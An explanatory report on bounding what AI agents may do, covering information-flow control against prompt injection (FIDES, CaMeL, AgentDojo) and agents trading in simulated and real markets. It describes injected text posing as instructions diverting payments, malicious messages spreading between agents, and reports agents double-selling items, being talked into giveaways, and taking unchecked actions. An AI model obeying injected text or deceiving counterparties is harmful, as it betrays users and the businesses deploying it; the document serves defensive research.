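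A gauge can measure rainfall in mm/h without knowing anything about the car. Rainfall values are also ordered. A car that copes with 7 mm/h will almost certainly cope with 5, so engineers can test near the limit and draw conclusions about lighter rain. For telephone agents, background noise is one condition of this kind, and a microphone can measure it in decibels. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, found that voice agents solved 31–51% of tasks in clean audio and 26–38% with noise and varied accents, while GPT-5 solved 85% in text. An airline could transfer a call to a person when the background noise gets too loud.

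Unlike rainfall, a customer's request has no unit of measurement. The same request can be phrased in endless ways, and requests with nearly the same wording can get different verdicts. Hong and colleagues found an example while trying to derive rules from another test, CRMArena-Pro. In that test, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", but to answer when the same question begins "after assessing recent discussions". This is probably a mistake in the test. A similar mistake in a table of rain limits, such as a line that both allowed and forbade 5 mm/h, would be easy to notice.

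One message can also contain several tasks. Mei Davis asks for a return and an exchange, each of which the policy permits alone but not together. Another customer might ask for refunds on next week's flight and on one already flown. A car whose domain excludes fog is outside that domain whenever it is in fog, even if the weather is otherwise good. An airline that judged messages the same way would refuse the legitimate refund because the customer also asked for one that isn't allowed. The boundary therefore has to apply to each action the agent takes rather than to the whole message. The agent has to separate the tasks itself, and in 2024 about a fifth of GPT-4o's failures in the shop came from completing only part of a compound request.

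The task can also change midway. One simulated bank customer has the agent freeze three debit cards, then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket. The airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but lets the agent cancel the ticket and book another. A good agent therefore cancels and rebooks, which gives the traveller much the same result. A filter on the opening message would have stopped this conversation at the start, and it would also have missed anything forbidden that came up later. Agents also tend to get worse as conversations grow longer.

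No instrument can measure what a customer is asking for, so companies often use another language model to judge whether the agent behaved correctly. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on 2,160 conversations from τ²-Bench. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the official scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge approved at least 10 of these conversations, and a stronger judge approved six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred. However, someone has to specify whether a change is expected, which is much easier for a test than for a live customer.

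### The same request in other words

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much wording affects an agent's accuracy by having GPT-4o write five new versions of each task, in the style of hurried people who make typos and abbreviate. They divided each agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. They tested only ordinary variation, not text written to mislead the agent.

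Among the 13 agents on Princeton's airline dashboard, this ratio ranges from 0.74 to 1.00, with a median of 0.93. The agent at 0.74 solved 42.3% of the original tasks, and rewording alone lowered that to about 31%. The most accurate agent fell from 83.1% to about 77%. Only the least accurate agent has a ratio of 1.00, and its accuracy had the least room to fall. With only 26 tasks, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

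Rewording reduced performance more on GAIA, a test in which agents answer open-ended questions using the web, files and code. Several models that had lost little on the airline tasks lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of possible actions. An airline agent has few valid sequences of tool calls, so it often finds the right one despite a slight misreading. On the web, an agent that makes the same misreading may start a different search, and each later step builds on that search.

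The rewordings do not always mean quite the same as the originals. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings already names France and Paris. That version is easier because the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from changes in meaning. This is hard to avoid, since a person or a model has to read both requests to establish that they mean the same.

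### Setting the envelope before the test

These problems also affect what a test can prove. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. Established methods require testers to bound the possible behaviours well enough "for a sample to stand for the whole", though not to list them all. This is harder with agents because they choose their own sources, act through tools and carry information from one step to the next. Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support broad claims about such systems. Narrower claims are still possible, but only if testers first specify a bounded mission envelope.

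For an airline, "the agent handles customer requests reliably" is too broad a claim to establish with any number of test conversations, because it is unclear what set of requests they would sample. "The agent cancels only unflown reservations that belong to the customer who has logged in" is narrow enough to test, and a program can enforce it.

An airline can reasonably estimate an agent's failure rate from a random sample of last month's logged conversations, because the sample represents that month's requests. But the mix of requests changes with every strike or snowstorm, and customers will learn which phrases get results. Richard and colleagues therefore want part of the evidence to come from monitoring in service, and they want test results to have an expiry date.

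### Forms, menus and typed arguments

An airline can get measurable limits back by restricting what the customer can say. On a form, the customer picks a reservation from a list and "cancel" from a menu, so every entry is as easy to check as the lane markings in Skoglund's road template. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a compromise for the τ²-Bench airline. The agent can ask a question in plain text or generate a web page with a form or a set of options. Customers can then explain their problem in their own words and use a form when the answer has to be exact. However, the agent designs the form, so it can leave out the option the customer needs.

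Forms make the service less useful. A returns form has no field for "whichever of these saves me more", so Mei Davis would have to work it out herself or phone someone. An airline needs a language model mainly for requests that don't fit a form.

Typed tool arguments restrict the agent without restricting the customer. The cancellation tool accepts only a reservation number, and a program checks the number against the database. Hong and colleagues found that such checks did not reduce usefulness, so airlines should probably start with them. But the agent still chooses the number. If a customer with two Tuesday flights asks to cancel "the Tuesday one", the agent may pick the wrong reservation and pass every check. Wrong arguments and wrong information accounted for more than half of GPT-4o's failures in the shop.

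Checks can cover much more than arguments. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) attaches machine-checkable conditions to each of 555 customer-relations tasks. These can cover the agent's actions, their order, its reply and the records it must leave unchanged. Sixteen systems met all of a task's conditions in 64% to 84% of cases. Someone had to write the conditions for each task beforehand, which an airline can't do for a request it hasn't received.

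The compensation rule illustrates the trade-off. To make it enforceable, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Taken literally, this check would reject a customer who writes "I'd like compensation" or asks the airline to pay for a night in a hotel. A limit on the amount would probably work better. If the agent could offer up to $50 on its own but needed a person's approval for anything more, the airline would no longer have to define what counts as asking. The agent would sometimes give $50 to customers who hadn't asked for it, but the airline could count those payments and decide whether it could afford them.

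## Microsoft's FIDES: limits by data sensitivity

An airline can put a dollar limit on what its agent gives away, but it has no similar unit for what the agent discloses, since even a ten-word reply can reveal a passport number. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, handles disclosure by attaching labels to data and checking them before a program acts. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied this method to software agents and built a system at Microsoft called FIDES. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which somebody places text in content the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The labels also limit which data an agent may pass on, and to whom.

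### How labels combine

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part records who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether an outsider could have written it or tampered with it. In the simplest version, each part has two values:

- Confidentiality: L ⊑ H (public, secret)
- Integrity: T ⊑ U (trusted, untrusted)

Here *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*. When an agent derives a piece of data *z* from *x* and *y*, the result gets the least restrictive label that covers both, which is called their join:

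ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

So L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U, which means a result is secret if any of its sources is secret, and untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

Companies usually need more than two levels of secrecy, so a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the sets. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not reply to Marco by itself, even though he isn't an attacker.

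Rules then connect labels to actions. Costa and colleagues use two:

- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if its context is trusted.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

A language model draws on its whole context when it writes, and nobody can reliably tell which source influenced which sentence. FIDES therefore labels each output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context.

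### A contract and a web page

Suppose Ana asks her agent to read a supplier's public web page and a confidential contract, summarise them and email the summary to Carla, who works for another company. Only Ana and her colleague Ben may read the contract. Their own lawyers drafted it, so it counts as trusted.

1. The session starts with Ana's request. The context is (T, everyone).
2. The agent reads the web page, which is (U, everyone). The context becomes (U, everyone).
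3. The agent reads the contract, which is (T, {Ana, Ben}). The context becomes (U, {Ana, Ben}).
4. The agent writes the summary, which inherits (U, {Ana, Ben}) even if it only mentions the web page.
5. The agent calls the email tool with Carla's address. The context is untrusted, so the call breaks the trusted-action rule. Carla is not in {Ana, Ben}, so it breaks the permitted-flow rule too. The system blocks the email or asks Ana to approve it.

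If the agent had read only one of the documents, the outcome would depend on how the company combines the two rules. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let an agent send an email that satisfied either rule, but required both rules to be satisfied for adding people to a calendar event.

| The agent has read | Context | Either rule is enough | Both rules must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the web page | (U, everyone) | Send | Block |
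| Only the contract | (T, {Ana, Ben}) | Send | Block |
| Both | (U, {Ana, Ben}) | Block | Block |

The looser policy lets the agent send a confidential contract to an outsider because the context contains no untrusted text. No outsider could have planted the instruction, so Ana presumably wanted the contract sent. However, an agent that misread Ana's request and chose the wrong recipient would still pass the check.

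### Keeping text away from the planner

With these rules alone, an ordinary agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it opened an email from outside. FIDES avoids this by limiting what the planner, the model that chooses each tool call, can see. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the planner can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the emails, so its context remains trusted.

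To summarize the emails, the planner sends the variable to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The summary comes back in another variable. A malicious email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, but it could not make the planner call a tool.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden data before it can continue. In one test task, the user wants a hotel room booked if the hotel's rating is above 4. The quarantined model can reduce the reviews to true or false, and the planner then reads only that value. Costa and colleagues propose adding a value's type to its label, so that a company could let a booking depend on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on untrusted free text. A fake review could still get a bad hotel booked by changing the answer from false to true. The planner can also read a variable's full contents, but its context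 then takes on the variable's label for the rest of the session.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two databases, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secret entries, and let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Then

*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means that the public entries are the same. In other words, the calls never copy a secret into a public place. But an observer can still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If it books a meeting room at a law firm only when a secret file mentions a merger, the booking gives the merger away. Preventing this as well would mean banning almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret. The proof also assumes that the labels are right and that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy.

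### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents under prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final state, in this case to see whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

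Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 when it hid data but didn't check its rules, and none when it also checked them. The ordinary agent also carried out none when it had the same checks. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data preserves some of the agent's usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 completed when not under attack. The averages weight each environment equally.

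| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES with checks completed 23 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. Opening the bill makes the context untrusted, and the system then blocks the payment. Genuine and forged bills have the same label, so the rule blocks payment of both.

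The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers chose the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field they had forgotten to label. A company deploying an agent can't label fields this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

AgentDojo's tasks may also be easier than real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. The best defence, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53.4% of them under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

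The checks also can't prevent poor judgement. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o decided that a large payment was suspicious without looking at the hidden payment descriptions, and changed the password. The rules permitted this because the context was still trusted.

### CaMeL, Prudentia and the first products

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, fixes its plan before it reads anything. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a second model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks the rules at every tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) contrasts this fixed plan with FIDES, which chooses one action at a time. Injected text cannot add a step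 to CaMeL's plan, but it can change the values used in a step, such as the time of a meeting. The fixed plan also rules out some ordinary requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list, because the model would have to read the list before it could write the plan.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, the successor to FIDES. Kolluri, who led it, was also on the FIDES team. Prudentia's planner uses the labels and rules to look for a plan that doesn't break the rules. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

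The researchers counted how many approvals the agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With GPT-5, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 52, FIDES needed 41 and Prudentia needed 7. Prudentia completed 73% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 57% for FIDES. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES and completed a smaller share of tasks without any. It also cost 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, about ten times as much as an ordinary agent with checks.

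These counts assume that people approve only what they should. Endorsement makes that harder, because a user who endorses the email has to notice if the seventh chore came from an attacker.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding agent, and GitHub's server for agents can now attach labels to the files and issues it returns. So far, the coding agent's rules cover only selected tools from GitHub's server.

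### Why sensitivity is unlike weather

A gauge can measure rainfall, but a sensitivity label usually starts with someone's decision about who should see a document. SecODD's data levels start the same way. Two careful people may label the same contract differently, and no instrument can determine which of them is right.

Sensitivity stays with the data, unlike fog, which a car can leave behind. If a contract is sensitive, so is every copy, summary and translation of it. An operator therefore can't define this limit by location, as Waymo does with its permitted area. Restricting an agent to certain folders doesn't help once it has copied something out of them.

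Sensitivity also depends on what the agent has already done. Each document it reads can narrow what it may do next. Under the looser email policy, Ana's agent could send Carla a summary of the web page and then open the contract. If it opened the contract first, the system would block an identical email. A car usually leaves its domain because conditions around it change, but the agent can leave its domain by reading a document, even when nothing around it has changed.

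An agent that has left its operating domain also can't return to it by reading more. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that a session's label can only stay the same or become more restrictive. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most eleven times, but a single confidential document may remove nine readers at once.

Sensitivity is easier to handle than weather in one respect. As long as the labels are right, software can compute the current label exactly before every action, with no sensor error. Leaving the domain is also fairly harmless if the check comes before the action. Ana's agent can still read documents and report to Ana but can't send things out, which is closer to a degraded driving mode than to a stop at the roadside.

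### Missing, wrong and ignored labels

Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a tool that fetches web pages and forgets to label it, the framework will treat every page the tool fetches as trusted. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block a lot of harmless work until developers had labelled every tool.

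Kravchenko and colleagues offer a third option, marking such data as "unknown". The agent may read and use the data, and the system looks for a proper label only when a rule depends on one. If the system can't establish the label, it blocks the action. This seems the best default of the three, because it postpones the labelling work without assuming what the label is.

Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted and private. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into one, any instructions hidden in the report are labelled trusted too. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) can use existing access lists to infer who may read a record, which saves labour but copies any mistakes in the lists. For example, a salary file in a folder open to all staff would be labelled as readable by all staff.

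An agent that saves notes for later sessions creates another gap, because a note may lose the label of the document it came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a tracker that follows information through paraphrases, decisions and stored memories. In 400 test scenarios, it was substantially better than FIDES at detecting where data had gone.

A correct label doesn't protect an email if the software ignores it. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that users had marked confidential, although companies had set rules to keep such emails away from it. Microsoft confirmed the fault in an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. A coding error had let Copilot read the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to TechInformed, and by 20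 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many customers or emails were involved. It told The Stack, in *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, that the users had written the emails themselves. That makes a leak to outsiders less likely, but the companies' rules still failed for about a month. An occasional test with a made-up confidential email in each folder would have revealed the fault sooner.

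### When everything becomes secret

The join rule is conservative, so labels tend to rise until they block useful work, a problem security researchers call label creep. For example, the average salary of 5,000 employees reveals almost nothing about any of them, but it is labeled secret because it comes from secret records.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this kind of control in groups of agents that pass data to one another. The simulation used no language model, and each task had up to 20 tool calls, some of which returned secret data. The share of calls that ended up labelled secret was lower when agents could send data to each other directly, because no agent in between picked up the label. It was also lower when the work was split among more agents, and when a few specialised agents held the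 tools that returned secret data.

These measures require someone to monitor the links. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Even the best arrangement did not stop the creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels.

A company can lower them by letting a person approve a single action or running the data through a program that removes the secrets. Kravchenko and colleagues add a way to avoid the problem, in which the agent opens a risky document in a temporary branch of the session and only an answer from a fixed list comes back. In tests, their system completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

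Labelling each item separately, instead of the whole session, also lets the agent do more of its work. However, *AgentKernel* (2026) concedes that an attacker can write text that blurs where one item ends and the next begins, and the system may then give part of that text too lenient a label.

### Harmless facts that are sensitive together

Label creep makes labels too strict, but the join rule can also make them too lax. The join of two public labels is public, whatever the data are. A postcode, a date of birth and a person's sex each fit thousands of people, but the three together often identify one. An agent that collects them from three public sources has produced sensitive data, but the result is still labelled public (L ⊔ L ⊔ L = L).

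To prevent this, a company would have to label combinations of items as well as single items. A customer record with 20 fields has 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 combinations of two or more fields, which is too many to review, so in practice someone has to list the few that are known to be dangerous. *SafeFlow* (2026) takes this approach, with optional labels for re-identification and for harm from aggregation. The operator has to define these labels and the patterns that count as evidence before the run starts, so the system can't recognise a combination that nobody thought of.

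Even a complete list would not be enough if the system applied it to each session separately. Three employees could each ask the agent for one of the three facts and compare answers afterwards, and no single session would contain all three.

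## Agents in simulated and real markets: limits by counterparty

A sensitivity label can stop an agent from sending a document to the wrong person only if the system can identify the recipient. Some agents deal constantly with counterparties, meaning people, organisations or other agents whose instructions they do not have to follow. A deployer may therefore want to limit which counterparties an agent deals with, and on what terms.

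For a car, the nearest equivalent to a counterparty is another road user. ISO 34503 puts road users among the dynamic elements, and an ODD can limit them by type, as the motorway example did by excluding pedestrians. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, add rules of engagement, which cover traffic laws, social norms and customary ways of signalling to and negotiating with other agents. A car that edges forward at a junction is negotiating. But road users mostly negotiate over who goes first and share an interest in avoiding a crash, whereas a shopping agent negotiates over money, and the seller gains whatever the agent concedes.

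### A simulated market for restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one of them. At the start, the agent isn't told which restaurants meet her requirements, and the restaurants aren't told her budget.

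The customer's gain from an order is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right plate for $10 is worth 22 − 10 = $12 to her. A $9 plate at a restaurant without live music is worth −$9.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced total welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search had found.

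The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which won 60% to 100% of the time, while the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the harm from longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to receive a bad proposal first. Restaurants would also gain more by replying faster than by improving their food.

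Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants or text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, and the fake awards and reviews also misled the small models.

### Bad deals with honest sellers

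All of those models are now more than a year old. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up from May 2026, tested newer ones and found that a seller doesn't have to lie to get the better of an agent. A buyer's agent negotiates over one product with a seller's agent, whose opening price is always more than the buyer would pay. The score is the share of the available gain that the buyer secures:

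score = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

Here *b* is the most the buyer would pay, *s* is the least the seller would accept and *p* is the agreed price. If *b* is $100 and *s* is $60, a deal at $98 scores 0.05.

Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, and the scores clustered near zero. GPT-4.1 barely negotiated. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually took sensible steps, such as making counter-offers, but got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its average score by only 0.12. The sellers' advantage may come from making the first offer. It can't come from a stronger model, because the seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which did no better than the others as a buyer.

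A stronger model has an advantage when the two sides use different models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading the real belongings of 69 employees, and no human approved the deals. In one market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In two parallel markets run only for the study, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought them for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

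The employees didn't notice, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. The strength of the other side's model affects results, but a deployer can't easily include it in an operating domain because the agent usually can't tell which model it is facing, and the user can't tell afterwards.

### A shop with colleagues for customers

In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, an agent met more mischievous counterparties while running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Staff messaged the agent on Slack and talked it into offering discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within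 days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief-executive agent refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the chief executive.

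Staff could still lead the agents into mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed-price onion contract, to be settled in January, until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for less than the minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company backed one suggestion. The shopkeeper believed the claim, and later announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

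Outsiders managed at least as much when Anthropic lent the agent to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, has since opened a shop for the general public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna handles the shop's hiring, stock and prices. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, mostly because sales didn't cover the cost of running the AI. The shop has had so few customers that it offers little evidence about how an agent copes with the public.

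### Five kinds of counterparty

A deployer could sort counterparties by how much a platform can verify about them.

| Counterparty | Identity | Authority | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Company login | A directory gives their role, but rarely their permission for one particular request | Their jobs discourage fraud, though not pranks or favours |
| Authenticated customers | Account and payment card, unless someone else is using them | Over their own orders only | They want to pay less; past orders and returns give some evidence of honesty |
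| Anonymous members of the public | Nothing | Nothing beyond what they have paid for | Unknown, and they lose little if caught |
| Known agents | A credential identifies the operator, but not today's model or instructions | A signed authorisation from the user, if the system supports one | A contract binds the operator; the agent's instructions stay private |
| Unknown agents | At most a key that nobody vouches for | As for known agents, if the platform can check who signed | Unknown, and one operator may run hundreds |

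The order of the rows reflects verification and has little to do with honesty. The staff in Project Vend belong in the top row because the agent could see who was writing, yet they repeatedly talked it into bad deals. The agent couldn't see whether their claims were true. A program could have checked the employee's claim about the vote against a list of votes, if anyone had kept one.

Customers can be easier for an agent to handle than staff, because a customer has authority only over their own orders or bookings. Staff can legitimately make unusual requests, so an agent that serves them has to accept some that would look suspicious from a customer.

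For known agents, permission to make contact and authority to make requests need separate checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called SAGA, in which permission to contact an agent doesn't authorise the requests that follow. For example, a supplier's agent might be allowed to ask about stock levels but need new authorisation for each order.

### The same account with a different model

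A platform can check a counterparty's identity at the moment of a deal. Judging its trustworthiness means predicting what it will do next, and even a correct identity may not support that prediction. A signature on an Agent Card, a file in which an operator describes its agent, has the same limitation.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market, changed the model or the instructions behind the same 20 agents, and ran it for another week. The 20 agents kept their personas, stock and trading histories, so a buyer who looked up one of these sellers on the first day of that week would have seen the same account and record in every version. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the sales these agents had agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition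 than advertised. Under instructions to exploit other traders, the share was 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5.

Sellers without malicious instructions were unreliable too. They were told to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully, yet all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, such attempts rose from 71 to 107. The simulated platform, like many real ones, doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Reserving it would probably prevent most of these double sales, whichever model was selling.

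Knowing a counterparty's identity still helps after a bad deal, because the buyer can complain, sue or leave a rating. Ratings deter cheating only if the seller expects to trade again under the same name, so an unknown agent that can open a new account has little reason to protect its reputation. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), each seller privately chooses a product's real quality and the quality it advertises. Buyers see the seller's reputation, the advertised quality, the price and any warranty, and learn the real quality only after paying.

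### Why traffic is easier to bound

Physics limits what other road users can do. A pedestrian can't step into the road at 60 km/h, so engineers can work out how much braking distance a car needs. Nothing comparable limits how persuasive a message can be or how many messages a determined person will send.

Counterparties also adapt to the agent. When staff in Project Vend tired of asking for discounts, they tried other schemes, such as buying gold bars below the market price. Bansal and colleagues did not measure such adaptation, because neither side of their market learned from earlier deals. Real restaurants that discovered the preference for first offers would start replying within milliseconds. Drivers may also learn to cut in front of cautious robotaxis, but they gain only a few seconds.

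A counterparty may also be passing on somebody else's request. Microsoft reports an earlier test in which a single malicious message got agents on a network to disclose private data and then pass the message along. Each agent received the message from another agent on the network, so checking the sender's identity would not have revealed where it originated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction.

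*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes using cryptography to trace the authority at every step back to a human who granted it. This would expose unauthorised requests, but it wouldn't help against a properly authorised agent misled by text planted in something it read, because the agent's credentials would still be valid.

### Chains of agents

When one agent delegates to another, the obvious safeguard is to give the second agent less authority than the first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) writes the chain as ⟨*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ⟩, where *p*₀ is a human and each later member receives its authority from the one before. The scope of each agent is

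*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*p*ᵢ)

so an agent may do only what its predecessor's scope and its own role both allow. For example, if the predecessor may order up to $5,000 from one approved supplier, and the agent's role allows orders of up to $500 from anyone, the result is up to $500 from the approved supplier.

The calculation is simple here because amounts and suppliers are easy to compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing a scope always requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the field. But it is hard to say, for example, whether "handle routine complaints" is narrower than "help unhappy customers".

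Even when each agent's authority is narrowed perfectly, agents can cause harm through their combined actions, a problem the Agent Reliability Profile calls on banks to record. Suppose an office manager may read suppliers' bids and write to suppliers. Her agent hands the reading to one agent and the writing to another, so each has less authority than she does. If the first agent includes a bid in its notes and the second quotes those notes in an email to a rival supplier, the rival learns the bid, even though both agents stayed within their scope and neither could have leaked it alone.

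*Bounded Agents* therefore adds a budget for the whole session, with ceilings on delegation depth, cumulative damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. The agents can't renegotiate these ceilings, which can only fall along the chain of delegation. The system also keeps a session history so it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. Software outside the agents does all of this, which is feasible inside one company. But if the manager's agent delegates to a supplier's agent, each company will normally have a record only of its own part of the chain.

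Authority can also grow or outlast its purpose as it passes along a delegation chain, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls authority drift. A check at the start of a long chain isn't enough, because the user may withdraw permission halfway through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says such a withdrawal should interrupt the agents at work, and warns that delegates may keep running after their supervisor has stopped. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security alert about an agent at either end of a delegation should likewise affect the workflow that depends on it, even if every credential is still valid. A deployer can avoid most of these problems by forbidding delegation, which the Agent Reliability Profile treats as a separate action class.

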